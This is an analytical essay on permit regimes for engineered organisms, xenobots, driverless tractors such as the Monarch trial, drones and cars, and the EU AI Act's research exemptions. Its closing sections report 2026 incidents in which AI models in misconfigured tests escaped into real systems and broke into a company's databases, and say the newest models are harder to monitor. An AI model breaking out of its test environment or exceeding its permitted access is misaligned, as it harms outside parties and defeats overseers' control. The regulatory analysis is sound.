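Talks on synthetic biology have been slow as well. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2024), decision 16/21 of the previous conference, again emphasised a precautionary approach. The Convention's *Synthetic biology* (2026) contains the draft that delegates then prepared for the next conference, COP17, with square brackets around the many passages they could not agree on. One bracketed paragraph would set up a new expert group, possibly to study the convergence of AI with synthetic biology. The bracketed alternative said that no new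 group was necessary. Delegates had not agreed whether to "remind" or "urge" countries to take a precautionary approach. As the Third World Network observed at the time, this left the major differences for the conference itself.

COP17 ended in Yerevan, Armenia, on 31 October 2026. The Convention on Biological Diversity's closing announcement, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), lists synthetic biology and the risk assessment of living modified organisms among the subjects of the conference's decisions but gives no details of either. The August draft therefore shows what countries were arguing about, but not which side prevailed. The pace was slow in any case, as the unbracketed part of the draft called for a review of the convention's work on synthetic biology since 2010 that would be ready only for COP19, and COP18 does not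 meet until 2028.

### Xenobots and rules that depend on genetic change

These laws mostly apply when somebody changes an organism's genes. Xenobots, named after the frog *Xenopus laevis*, are an awkward case because their makers rearranged cells without changing their genes.

In 2020 Kriegman and colleagues at the University of Vermont and Tufts University used a simulator to evolve bodies made of virtual tissue blocks, some passive and some that contracted like muscle. Their algorithm selected arrangements that moved well, and a researcher then shaped real frog skin and heart cells to match some of the best designs. The resulting organisms were less than a millimetre across and could crawl through water for about a week on energy stored in their cells.

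In 2021 the team reported a form of reproduction. In a dish containing thousands of loose frog cells, swimming clusters pushed some into piles, and the larger piles developed into new clusters that could swim and build piles in turn. This normally stopped after a generation or two. Using an evolutionary search in simulation, the team found that C-shaped parents kept it going longer.

The European Union's directive defines an organism as any biological entity capable of replication or of transferring genetic material. A pile-building xenobot could arguably meet that definition, but its genetic material is that of an ordinary frog, so it is not a genetically modified organism and the directive does not apply. It also lacks the novel combination of genetic material that the Cartagena Protocol requires. If a researcher added a gene to make its cells glow so they were easier to track, the xenobot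 would need a permit for release. The need for a permit would then depend on a gene that might not affect how the xenobot moved or reproduced, rather than on the evolved body that does.

The Convention on Biological Diversity has a wider working definition of synthetic biology, which includes designing and redesigning "living organisms, and biological systems" as well as genetic material. Xenobots fit this definition fairly well, but it only determines what countries discuss and does not require anyone to get a permit. A report by one of the convention's expert groups (2026) cites an earlier conclusion that organisms from current synthetic biology are similar to living modified organisms under the protocol. That may be true of nearly all of them, but xenobots could be an exception.

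The gap in the law matters more than the present danger. Xenobots cannot feed, and a pond has no supply of the loose frog embryo cells they use to reproduce. Their offspring do not inherit the C shape, which a person has to cut, so the conditions for natural selection are mostly missing. But a xenobot that could eat and pass on its shape would still have no added genes. A rule meant to cover it would have to be based on whether a thing can reproduce, spread and vary, however it was made. The European reform for gene-edited plants moves slightly in this direction by focusing on the resulting plant, though its purpose is to exempt more organisms from the permit system.

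### Where the comparison with AI fails

The general structure of the permit system for organisms would be the easiest part to apply to AI. The applicant has to provide the evidence, research and marketing need separate consents, and each stage requires results from the one before. The system's definition of marketing is also useful because it includes making something available to third parties free of charge. A company that lets anyone download a model's weights, which are as hard to recall as pollen, is doing this, and for a modified organism it would need the fullest form of consent.

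The most obvious difference between engineered organisms and self-copying models is speed. A maize trial lasts a season and a mosquito generation takes weeks, so regulators have time to evaluate one step before the next could begin by itself. If self-copying models doubled every few days, as Anthropic forecast, an authority that meets quarterly could not supervise them by reading reports. The operator would need a technical limit that stops the copying until somebody has evaluated the results.

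Software is easier to observe than a modified organism, at least while it stays where its operator put it. To find out how far a modified mosquito has spread, researchers set traps over a wide area and test the DNA of what they catch, whereas a computer can record every copy of a program when it is made. The directive requires traceability at considerable expense to seed companies, but for software, traceability would be cheap and close to complete. Tracing would fail for copies on machines that the operator does not control, which are the ones a regulator would most want to find.

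Inspecting a file is also not enough to predict what it will do. Engineers can read every number in a neural network and still have to run it to see how it behaves, just as biologists can read a mosquito's whole genome and still have to observe it in cages to learn how it mates. Software has the advantage that a team can run the same version many thousands of times from the same starting point, which ecologists cannot do with field trials in a village.

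The case-by-case rule is hard to apply to machines that learn. von Kries and Winter argue that an applicant may rely on somebody else's study only if it concerned the same modified organism and used similar conditions and methods, because a gene inserted at a different place in the genome may have different effects. A weeding robot that retrains itself every night arguably becomes a new case each time. Crop regulators rarely face this problem, since a seed company sells the variety it tested. For a learning robot, an authority would have to approve a range within which the controller may change and require new tests for anything outside it.

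Geographic isolation may be the hardest part to transfer to AI. James and colleagues can recommend an isolated place for the first release because mosquitoes have to fly across the water to leave it. Robots also have to travel, so an island or a walled quarry would contain them similarly, provided that they cannot transmit their controllers by radio. A program on the internet can reach a computer in another country as easily as one in the next room, so its first release can be isolated only if somebody builds a boundary.

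## How do farm and other field robots get permission to work without a driver?

Driverless tractors should be much easier to regulate than gene drive mosquitoes, because they have a stop button and cannot reproduce. Yet California has been debating since 2018 whether they may work near people, and at the end of 2026 it still has no rule written for them. The state did allow a staged trial with detailed conditions, but the trial produced little evidence about how safely the tractor would work around farmhands, which was the most important question.

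### A rule written for drivers

A Standards Board writes California's workplace safety rules, and the Division of Occupational Safety and Health (Cal/OSHA) enforces them. One of these rules requires any self-propelled farm machine moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441* (Berg, 2022) traces the requirement to about 1960 and its present wording to 1977. According to Agri-Pulse, a farm news service, the rule was meant to prevent rollovers and to stop people from jumping off moving machines.

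The rule has exceptions for slow machines. The operator of a machine that follows a furrow may be on foot if the machine moves at no more than two miles per hour and the operator stays within ten feet of the controls, with a good view of any workers nearby. So even in the 1970s, whether an operator could leave the seat depended on the speed, the task and who was nearby.

In November 2018 the Association of Equipment Manufacturers asked for a much broader exception, which would have let operators stay off any highly automated machine as long as they followed the manufacturer's instructions. The Cal/OSHA Standards Board refused in May 2019 because there was very little data on safety (*Petition File No. 571 Decision*, 2019). The refusal seems reasonable, since the proposed wording would have left workers with no protection beyond those instructions.

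### The Monarch trial

Monarch Tractor, a Californian start-up, built a 40-horsepower electric tractor that could drive itself through a vineyard. It used satellite positioning accurate to within about two inches, and it detected people with eight cameras and a neural network trained on pictures of people. In August 2021, after 19 months of discussion, Cal/OSHA granted the company a temporary experimental variance, which is permission to depart from a safety rule to test another way of protecting workers.

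The variance had three stages:

| Stage | Who supervises the tractor | Minimum length | What opens the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A trained operator on board | 500 hours and one year | No close calls, incidents, injuries or accidents, and data that satisfy Cal/OSHA |
| 2 | An operator elsewhere on the site, with live video and a remote stop | Another 500 hours, with all four seasons covered by the end | The same |
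| 3 | An operator elsewhere on the site, with live video | None | No further stage; the company reports every six months |

It covered three tractors, identified by serial number, at two vineyards. They could do only certain jobs in the vines, such as mowing and spraying, at up to 3.1 miles per hour, and could not cross a public road. A tractor had to give a warning if a person was 16 to 33 feet away in the direction of travel. It had to start braking if the person was 7 to 16 feet away, and stop completely before anyone came within 7 feet. The company had to test the detection system in the field before every working day.

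The conditions also required anyone entering the field to wear a reflective vest and receive training, and banned napping and listening to music through headphones there. These precautions are sensible, but the tractor's safety record would partly reflect how well people had learned to behave around it, and might be worse on a farm with untrained visitors.

The conditions also covered emergency stops and malfunctions. If a worker pressed an emergency stop in the second stage, the remote operator had to speak to someone beside the tractor before moving it again. If the tractor failed to warn or brake as required, it had to stay where it was until someone had examined it and made any necessary repairs. Cal/OSHA could make unannounced visits, interview workers in private, and revoke the variance immediately if it thought workers were at risk.

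Monarch reported 590 hours of autonomous operation, with 40,498 detections of people and no injuries. Cal/OSHA considered this too little to show that the tractor was as safe as one with a driver. By the 3/n rule, 590 hours without an injury are compatible with a rate as high as one injury every 200 hours or so. The detections average more than one a minute, so the cameras were probably detecting the same few people repeatedly, and the count leaves out anyone they missed. For at least 500 of the 590 hours, a trained operator was on board, ready to intervene.

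The most serious problem was that workers had been moved out of the test field, which Cal/OSHA staff discovered when they visited the trial in February 2022. Berg wrote that this defeated the purpose of the variance, which was to find out whether the tractor could avoid people. Monarch's chief of staff, Jake Winters, later replied that the trial covered spraying and weeding, when no employee would normally be present, and that Cal/OSHA had barred workers from coming within 16 feet of the tractor. Agri-Pulse reports that the company used a test dummy instead, which Cal/OSHA staff publicly disparaged. The original conditions did not include a 16-foot exclusion zone, though Cal/OSHA said in 2022 that it would have to revise them.

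Whoever was to blame, the trial had the same weakness as the maize trials in which nobody counted butterflies. A tractor in a field without workers will injure none of them, whether or not it can avoid them. A dummy is a good way to begin, because a team can put it behind a vine a hundred times without endangering anyone, but it can't move suddenly as a worker might, for example by bending down to fix an irrigation line just as the tractor turns.

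### The refusal of 2022

In December 2021, before the second stage of the trial had begun, Monarch petitioned the board to turn the variance into a general rule. The proposed rule would let any manufacturer remove the operator after certifying that its technology had passed two stages like those in the trial.

Cal/OSHA recommended refusing the petition until the trial was complete, but staff of the Cal/OSHA Standards Board wanted an advisory committee to start work on a rule. In *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation*, Kernazitskas (2022) pointed out that an autonomous tractor's controls may not be on the tractor, so a person watching it on a laptop might be "stationed at the vehicular controls". Cal/OSHA did not find that wording ambiguous. The board's *Proposed Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board* agreed with Cal/OSHA on both points, and the petition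 failed by four votes to three in June 2022, as Precision Farming Dealer reported.

Several board members also objected that farmworkers and their unions had played no part in the trial. According to Agri-Pulse, neither vineyard had a union. David Thomas, the board's chair and a construction union leader, said people who could lose their jobs at the employer's whim were "not going to say anything". Another member, David Harrison, thought immigrant workers on such farms were the least likely to report a serious hazard.

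This objection concerns the data as well as the lack of consultation. The trial depended on people reporting close calls, and a single one could stop it from advancing, so the company had an incentive not to hear of any. If frightened workers kept quiet, the record would look the same as if nothing had happened. Private interviews with Cal/OSHA would help, but a seasonal worker might reasonably doubt how private they were. By the time of the vote, Winters put the total at more than 1,300 hours without a close call, but that figure depends on workers having reported any that occurred.

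The growers' side also had a good argument. Stavros Vougioukas, an agricultural engineer at the University of California, Davis, had told Cal/OSHA during the first petition that farm automation was not yet a solved problem. But in 2022 he urged the state to move faster, because some accidents would appear only after many machines had worked for a long time in varied conditions. A trial at two vineyards could not provide that experience, and the variance included no criteria for allowing wider use. Both sides were in effect objecting that the trial was too small, but they drew opposite conclusions.

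### Fields without workers

In an August 2024 memo, Cal/OSHA stated that farmers could use driverless machines when nobody else was present, because a field without employees is not a workplace under the agency's jurisdiction. This was a modest change in position. ISHN, a safety magazine, had reported at the time of the manufacturers' petition that Cal/OSHA already read the rule as applying only when workers shared the field with the machine. The memo gave farmers an official statement to rely on.

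The growers' safety argument for driverless machines is very strong for work in an empty field. *Farm groups seek new autonomous tractor regulation*, in Western Livestock Journal, cites government data showing that rollovers are the leading cause of fatal accidents on farms. Tim Bucher, the head of Agtonomy, which makes software for driverless tractors, once suffered a severe concussion when a tractor rolled over several times. With no driver aboard, nobody can be crushed at the wheel in a rollover or exposed to pesticide while driving a sprayer. *Safety standards could be preventing greater safety in Mendocino County's vineyards?* (Coryell, 2026) describes machines that treat vine disease with ultraviolet lamps, so organic growers don't need to spray at all.

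The safety argument for removing the driver is weaker for work that needs people nearby, such as harvesting lettuce, where employees walk beside the tractor and trailer. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau told Rice Farming that for many types of farm work "you need to have people around". Removing the driver does not protect these workers, and it takes away the person who might have seen them. Yet growers still want to automate these jobs.

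### The dispute since 2025

In November 2024 the board, under a new chair, Joseph Alioto, agreed to set up the advisory committee that farm groups had long requested. Its 26 members came from farming, manufacturing, labour, universities and state agencies. This time, groups including the UFW Foundation, Líderes Campesinas and the Teamsters represented farmworkers, according to The Mendocino Voice.

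The committee found almost no data on injuries from autonomous tractors anywhere, mainly because accident records do not distinguish autonomous tractors from ordinary ones. Agri-Pulse reported that at the committee's first meeting, Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers said the state needed data to update the law but had to collect the data under a law that banned the machines. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Electronic Summary Version* (2025) found little consensus as of June 2025.

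Later that year the board's staff set out four options:

- allow only light, slow, low-powered machines in fields with people;
- require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing, as California does for driverless cars;
- require Cal/OSHA to approve each machine before commercial use, with prompt reports of accidents and near misses;
- take no new action, and rely on variances.

Staff preferred to require advance approval wherever workers are present, but growers and manufacturers thought this unworkable. Miiller expected hundreds of applications to overwhelm Cal/OSHA, and the investor Connie Bowen argued that start-ups that raise money every 18 months could not survive a year's wait for a permit. Little called the existing ban absurd because it applies only to farms, while similar machines already work without a rider in parks and along roadsides. Many in the industry wanted the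 state to accept machines that meet international standards, or at least to allow them temporarily while California gathered its own data. Bucher told Cal-OSHA Reporter that artificial intelligence now controls machines as well as a person does and "should be considered an operator".

Labour representatives wanted more evidence first. Rob Carrion of the Operating Engineers union asked for information on incidents and near misses. In 2022 the California Labor Federation had argued that only a driver on the tractor at all times could guarantee safety. Unions have also warned of job losses, although Cal/OSHA has no authority over those.

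The industry is probably right that an agency with a long backlog could not examine every model quickly, but that is a reason to give the agency more staff or to group similar machines together, not to let manufacturers certify themselves. Bucher's proposal would also settle the dispute by definition. Under the rule, the operator must see people and stop in time, and the Monarch trial was supposed to test whether the software does this as well as a person.

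According to Cal-OSHA Reporter's *California's Ag Workforce of the Future*, Alioto quickly dismissed the staff's recommendations. The manufacturers' association, AEM, welcomed the outcome as a "reset" in its *California Advocacy* (2025). The Mendocino Voice checked every board agenda from January to August 2026 and found no item on autonomous equipment. The Cal/OSHA Standards Board then announced a stakeholder meeting for 1 December 2026. Its *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* calls this the first meeting and lists the section of the rules to be revised as "TBD". The 1977 wording therefore still applies whenever workers are in the field.

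Monarch collapsed before it could benefit from any new rule. Thorpe reports in *Caterpillar Absorbs Tech Stack from Struggling Autonomy Startup Monarch Tractor* that the company laid off its staff in late 2025 and left its headquarters in April 2026, and that Caterpillar acquired its technology. Farm Equipment relayed a complaint from a winemaker who had tested a Monarch tractor for three years and said that it hit the vines and was dangerous when driving itself. This is one customer's account, but a trial at two chosen vineyards can easily miss such problems. Cal/OSHA said after the collapse that the variance remained in place, though its five-year term was due to end in August 2026 unless extended. The agency was also evaluating variances for two other companies.

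### What ISO 18497 asks for

The standard growers usually have in mind is ISO 18497, from the International Organization for Standardization. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The 2018 edition, which Kernazitskas summarises, set out general principles. The machine must detect people and other obstacles, determine its own position and stay inside its working area. Before each movement, it must confirm that the hazard zone is clear. If something enters the zone, the machine must sound or show an alarm and go into a defined safe state. A local or remote operator must be able to supervise, start and stop it.

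The 2024 edition replaced this with four parts. The first covers design principles and vocabulary for partly or fully autonomous machines, the second obstacle protection, the third autonomous operating zones, and the fourth verification and validation. For the weeding robot, a manufacturer would define the safe state (perhaps wheels braked and arm folded), mark out the lettuce field as the operating zone, and then test whether the robot stops for a person and stays inside the boundary.

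Separate parts for zones and for validation help regulators because they give an inspector a way to check that a machine stays in the field. But Kernazitskas noted that the 2018 edition contained no specific benchmarks, and a standard that covers everything from a seeding robot to a large tractor can hardly set one figure for how often a machine may fail to detect a person. Somebody still has to decide how well a machine must perform on a particular farm, and Monarch's 7-foot stopping distance was one such decision.

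### Cars, trucks and drones

California already has a staged permit system for driverless vehicles on public roads. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment, which lets a company offer the vehicle to the public. To get the second permit, a manufacturer must have tested the vehicle in controlled conditions like those it will meet, and must provide a link to a remote operator and a plan for dealing with the police. To get the third, the manufacturer must also submit its test results. Draft rules published in April 2025 proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles per stage for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. Testing over those distances would reveal common faults, but 50,000 miles is a tiny fraction of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to assess the risk of fatal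 crashes.

The department can also send a company back to an earlier stage. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged the person about 20 feet while pulling over. The department suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying the vehicles were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers. A regulator can do this with cars because each one has an owner and a garage to return to, unlike a low-threshold gene drive.

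In 2026 the state opened the same system to heavy trucks. Rodríguez (2026) reported the decision in May, in *California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback*, and the Teamsters sued in August to overturn it (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*). Days after the lawsuit, Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). By September a Kodiak truck was carrying produce between Fresno and Los Angeles with a safety driver at the wheel (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2026, *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot*). A self-driving tractor with an operator in the seat is also legal, but for the next step a tractor company has to negotiate its own variance, while Kodiak can look up which permit it needs.

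European drone rules rely less on fixed stages. In the lowest-risk category, the pilot must keep the drone in sight. To fly it out of sight, an operator generally needs authorisation from the national aviation authority, usually based on a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. The operator works out a ground risk from the drone's size and speed and the number of people underneath, and an air risk from the chance of meeting other aircraft. The higher these risks, the stronger the evidence the authority expects about the drone, the crew and the procedures. The operator must also show that the drone will not leave its permitted area, with stronger evidence if the neighbouring area is crowded.

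A drone operator who clears everyone from the ground below is assigned a lower ground risk, much as a Californian farmer avoids the operator rule by keeping workers out of the field. The drone system's ground risk rises in small steps from empty land to scattered houses to a town. California's tractor rule has only two levels, a field with workers and a field without, and the staff's first option would have added a level between them.

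### What the permission is for

These permits mostly specify the conditions a machine may work in, rather than how intelligent it must be. Monarch's variance specified the vineyards, jobs, top speed and distance from people. Cruise's first deployment permit, issued in 2021, covered parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. at up to 30 miles per hour. Drone authorisations depend heavily on who the drone will fly over.

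Permission to work without a driver usually states where the machine may go and what it may do there. This makes sense because an inspector can measure a speed or look at a map, but nobody can tell from reading a neural network whether it will recognise a person lying on the ground. Limits on speed and place also keep working when the AI fails. A tractor moving at three miles per hour gives most people time to step aside even if it hasn't detected them. Regulators do examine the technology too, for instance through test results and simulations, and the EU's Machinery Regulation goes further by addressing self-evolving behaviour directly.

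Monarch's variance came closer than most to covering the AI itself. Hours counted towards a stage only for tractors with the same safety hardware and software, and the company had to report any upgrade to the computer that ran the neural network. But it could wait until the stage was complete to report the upgrade, and no condition expressly restarted the count of hours. A tractor could therefore enter the second stage with software that had driven for only a few of the 500 hours.

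### What the permits leave out

Cal/OSHA protects workers, so none of the variance's 27 conditions protects soil or wildlife. The allowance for empty fields has the same gap, because a field without employees is outside the agency's jurisdiction even if it contains a fawn or a nest of skylarks. Young animals often lie still when a mower approaches, and a detector trained on pictures of people may not recognise them. Human drivers miss many of them too, but they stop work in the evening, while a driverless mower can work through the night, when other animals are active.

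Soil damage is also easy to overlook because it builds up slowly, and no single pass of a machine would count as an incident. A heavy machine on wet ground compresses the soil, and the effect can last for years. A driver might see the wheels sinking and stop for the day, whereas a machine that stops only for obstacles, lost satellite signals and failed sensors would carry on. Automation could also reduce the damage, since a farmer with no driver to pay can use several small, light robots instead of one big tractor. The outcome depends on weight, weather and the number of passes, which a worker safety permit would not need to cover except where they affect people.

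Permits based on individual machines also do little to address faults shared across a fleet. In *Monarch Tractor CEO—‘We should have pivoted harder and faster’*, Monarch's chief executive told AgFunderNews that the company had put more than 500 machines into use. If each of 500 tractors had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance per day of developing a fault that stopped it from detecting people, one tractor would develop the fault every two days on average, and farms would regularly have to deal with a single dangerous machine. If the fault could arrive only through a shared software update, with the same 1 in 1,000 chance per day, the average would be the same, but there would be no new faults on nearly every day, and when the fault did arrive, all 500 tractors would have it at once.

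Months of good results from such a fleet are weaker evidence than they look, because the 500 tractors are not independent tests of the next update. But the first accident caused by a shared fault reveals what is wrong with every machine, and the manufacturer may be able to stop them all remotely. That helps only if somebody reports the accident quickly and the stop command does not depend on the faulty software.

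Robots that learn from each other would be harder to supervise. If the weeding robots exchanged controllers by radio, they could end the summer running software that nobody had tested, while still having the same serial numbers and meeting every condition about place, speed and distance.

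## Where do AI and machinery laws draw the line today?

California's tractor rule took its present form in 1977, long before anyone had to consider tractors that learn. In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation of 2023 sets safety requirements for machines, including robots, and the AI Act of 2024 covers AI systems with or without a body. In July 2026 the EU amended both with a third law, whose official text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

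Most of the AI Act's requirements apply once a company places a system on the market (makes it available in the EU for the first time) or puts it into service (supplies it for first use or starts using it itself). A robot may leave simulation years before either happens, so the Act needs separate rules for the time in between.

### Two exemptions for research

Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts any research, testing or development activity, including commercial work, on a system or model before its release. But its last sentence, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption.

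A company developing a weeding robot can therefore run its simulator and test the robot in a laboratory arena without applying the Act. A trial on the fenced outdoor plot probably counts as real-world testing, because the Act distinguishes only between "a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment" and everywhere else, even though the fence protects the neighbours about as well as the arena walls do.

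Article 2(6) does not mention real-world testing. A university that built a population of evolving robots purely to study evolution, and released them on a moor, could therefore argue that the AI Act does not apply to them, even though they were in open use. The word "sole" in Article 2(6) limits this argument. If a company paid for the robots and hoped to sell the results, the project would have to rely on Article 2(8), which does not cover real-world testing. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, adds that an ordinary AI product doesn't become exempt because researchers use it. In practice it may be hard to tell which exemption applies. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, an article on a healthcare management site, warns that the boundary between scientific and commercial objectives is often blurred.

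The Machinery Regulation has a narrower research exemption, which covers machinery specially built for research and for temporary use in laboratories, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA. The robots on the moor would not qualify. An exemption based on place is also easier to enforce, because an inspector can see whether a robot is in a laboratory but largely has to take the researchers' word for the robot's purpose.

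### Permission to test in the real world

Article 3(57) of the EU AI Act defines testing in real-world conditions as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. The purpose must be to gather reliable data and to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A company that wants to run such a test can join a regulatory sandbox or apply under Article 60.

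Articles 57 to 59 of the AI Act cover sandboxes, in which a company and a national authority agree on a plan for developing and testing a system for a limited time before release. The plan can include supervised tests in the real world. If a significant risk appears that nobody can reduce, the authority can suspend the tests temporarily or permanently. The company remains liable for any damage to others, but the authority will not fine it for breaking the Act as long as it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. Article 58 leaves the detailed arrangements to the European Commission. Article 59 lets participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose, under strict conditions and only for projects in the public interest. The 2026 amendments also allow the Commission's AI Office to open a sandbox at EU level, mainly for systems that a developer builds on its own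 general-purpose model.

Article 60 covers tests outside a sandbox, but only of high-risk systems. These include AI for sensitive purposes such as recruitment and education, and safety-related AI in certain regulated products. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 60*, which shows the amended text, sets out what a company must do if, for example, it wants three employers to try software that ranks job applicants.

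The company writes a test plan that covers the objectives, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring. It sends the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. Under the Cartagena Protocol on engineered organisms, by contrast, a missing reply never counts as consent. The company then registers the test in an EU database. The test can last up to six months, or up to twelve if the company notifies the authority and explains why it needs more time.

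The applicants must give informed consent under Article 61. According to the text at Mishcon de Reya, the company must tell them what the test is for, how long it lasts, what rights they have and how they can ask for a decision to be reversed or disregarded. They may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Police may test without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, provided that neither the test nor its outcome harms the people involved. Qualified staff must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard the software's decisions, so that an employer can still invite someone to an interview if the software wrongly rejects them.

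The authority can inspect the test without warning. The company must report any serious incident and either reduce the danger immediately or stop the test. Under Article 76, the authority can also suspend or end a test, or order changes to it.

These rules protect participants better than bystanders. The Act defines a "subject" of testing as someone who takes part, so a farmhand who works beside a robot might be asked to consent, but a walker on the footpath would not. Article 60 also has no equivalent of the step-by-step principle. The company does not have to show that the system did well in simulation before applying to test it, although an authority could reasonably ask for this evidence.

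### Robots after the 2026 amendments

Article 60 of the AI Act no longer covers most robots, because the 2026 amendments moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, which lists the EU's existing product laws. High-risk AI in products under Section A, such as toys and medical devices, has to meet the Act's own requirements. For products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, only a few articles of the Act apply directly, and the rest of the requirements come through the product's own law.

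The new *Article 60a* (Future of Life Institute) lets a member state allow real-world tests of Section B products if it first adopts a national framework for them. The company and the authority must agree on the test plan, and silence does not count as agreement. The framework must also include most of the conditions in Article 60, such as consent, expert oversight and the six-month limit. It may leave out the condition that people can reverse and disregard the system's decisions. This omission is understandable, since a collision can't be reversed, but that condition is the only one in Article 60 that deals directly with reversibility. A national framework could replace it with, for instance, a rule that the first trials take place where a mistake would damage only the company's own property.

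Countries do not have to adopt a testing framework. In November 2026 the Commission briefed national representatives on frameworks for testing autonomous vehicles, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Farm robots may have to wait longer, and they cannot yet rely on the sandbox rules either, because those apply to machinery only once the AI Act's requirements have become part of machinery law.

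The amendments changed several dates as well:

| Rule in the AI Act | Date set in 2024 | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Research exemptions and the definition of real-world testing | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Article 60 procedure for real-world tests | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Every member state has a working sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk purposes such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
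| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A company can therefore already apply to test recruitment software against requirements that it won't have to meet until December 2027.

### When a laboratory test reaches real systems

The definition of real-world testing is written for planned real-world tests. It probably does not cover several of the 2026 incidents, in which a model in a misconfigured test broke into a real company instead of a simulated one.

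The model was acting outside a simulated environment, but the definition also requires a test of the system "for its intended purpose", which the Act ties to what the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. No developer specifies breaking into strangers' databases as a purpose. The tester must also intend to check the system against the Act's requirements, whereas these exercises measured how well the models could hack. The developers of the most capable models have a legal duty to evaluate them, so a lawyer could argue that the exercises served the Act in a broad sense, but hacking would still not be the models' intended purpose.

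If the accident was not real-world testing, it remains part of the exempt testing under Article 2(8). This is odd, because the exemption would then cover a system that reaches the real world by mistake but not one that a company takes there deliberately. Counting the accident as real-world testing would achieve little, because Article 60's procedure covers only high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model in a hacking exercise is not normally one.

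Article 55 of the Act may be more useful. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. They must assess and reduce such risks, including those that arise from a model's development, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The word "development" suggests that these duties begin before release. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese business site, calls this exclusion a structural gap, since the escaped OpenAI models were in internal testing.

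The legal position might therefore depend on the model's status at the time of the test, even though the effect on the company whose database it entered would be much the same. If the developer had already released the model and was testing it again, the exclusion for research before release would not apply. The exclusion probably would apply if the developer was testing an internal research model that it never meant to sell.

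### The Commission's response

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

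In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's (2026) account of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the AI Office had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the EU had asked leading developers, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. According to Uuk, the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor.

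On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin that month or slip to January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could legally amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

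This theory doesn't depend on the definition of real-world testing, which is probably wise. The Commission would have to show that the developers should have foreseen the escape and guarded against it, but not that they were running an unauthorised trial. It would also have to show that the duty to assess risks applied during the tests. Lawyers had already questioned this in October, arguing that the research exemption puts testing beyond the Act's reach.

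### Should work before release stay exempt?

The exemption has good practical reasons behind it. Developers find out whether a model is dangerous by testing it, so requiring proof of safety before any test would prevent the tests that provide it. Most experiments also affect nobody outside the laboratory, and a university team of three could not afford the paperwork that a large company can. Developers must still follow other laws, such as data protection law, and may have to pay for damage their models cause.

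But those other laws may not be enough. Huxiu's commentary points out that a person who did what the OpenAI models did would have committed several crimes. Hacking offences generally require intent, though, and a developer that misconfigured a server did not intend to break into anything. The commentary also argues that the Act is written for finished models, whereas developers now run very capable models internally for long periods. Some of that use goes beyond research. A company that lets an unreleased model write the code for its products is arguably putting an AI system into service for its own use. If so, the exemption for work before release would no longer apply to that system.

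The AI Act's exemption for testing seems reasonable when the test is isolated, but much less so when nobody has checked that it is. The Act has no equivalent of the containment classes for laboratory work on engineered micro-organisms. At least for the most capable models, it could make the exemption conditional on evidence that the test environment has no route to outside systems.

### Machines that rely on learning for safety

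The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to be safe enough to sell or use and sets out who has to confirm this. It has no separate test for whether the machine is still in simulation. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, although the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) still gives the original date of 14 January. It aims to protect people, "where appropriate" domestic animals and property, and "where applicable" the environment. Wild animals are harder to bring under this wording than domestic ones.

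Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. Six categories need an assessment by an outside body. Four of them are conventional, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two involve machine learning:

- safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions;
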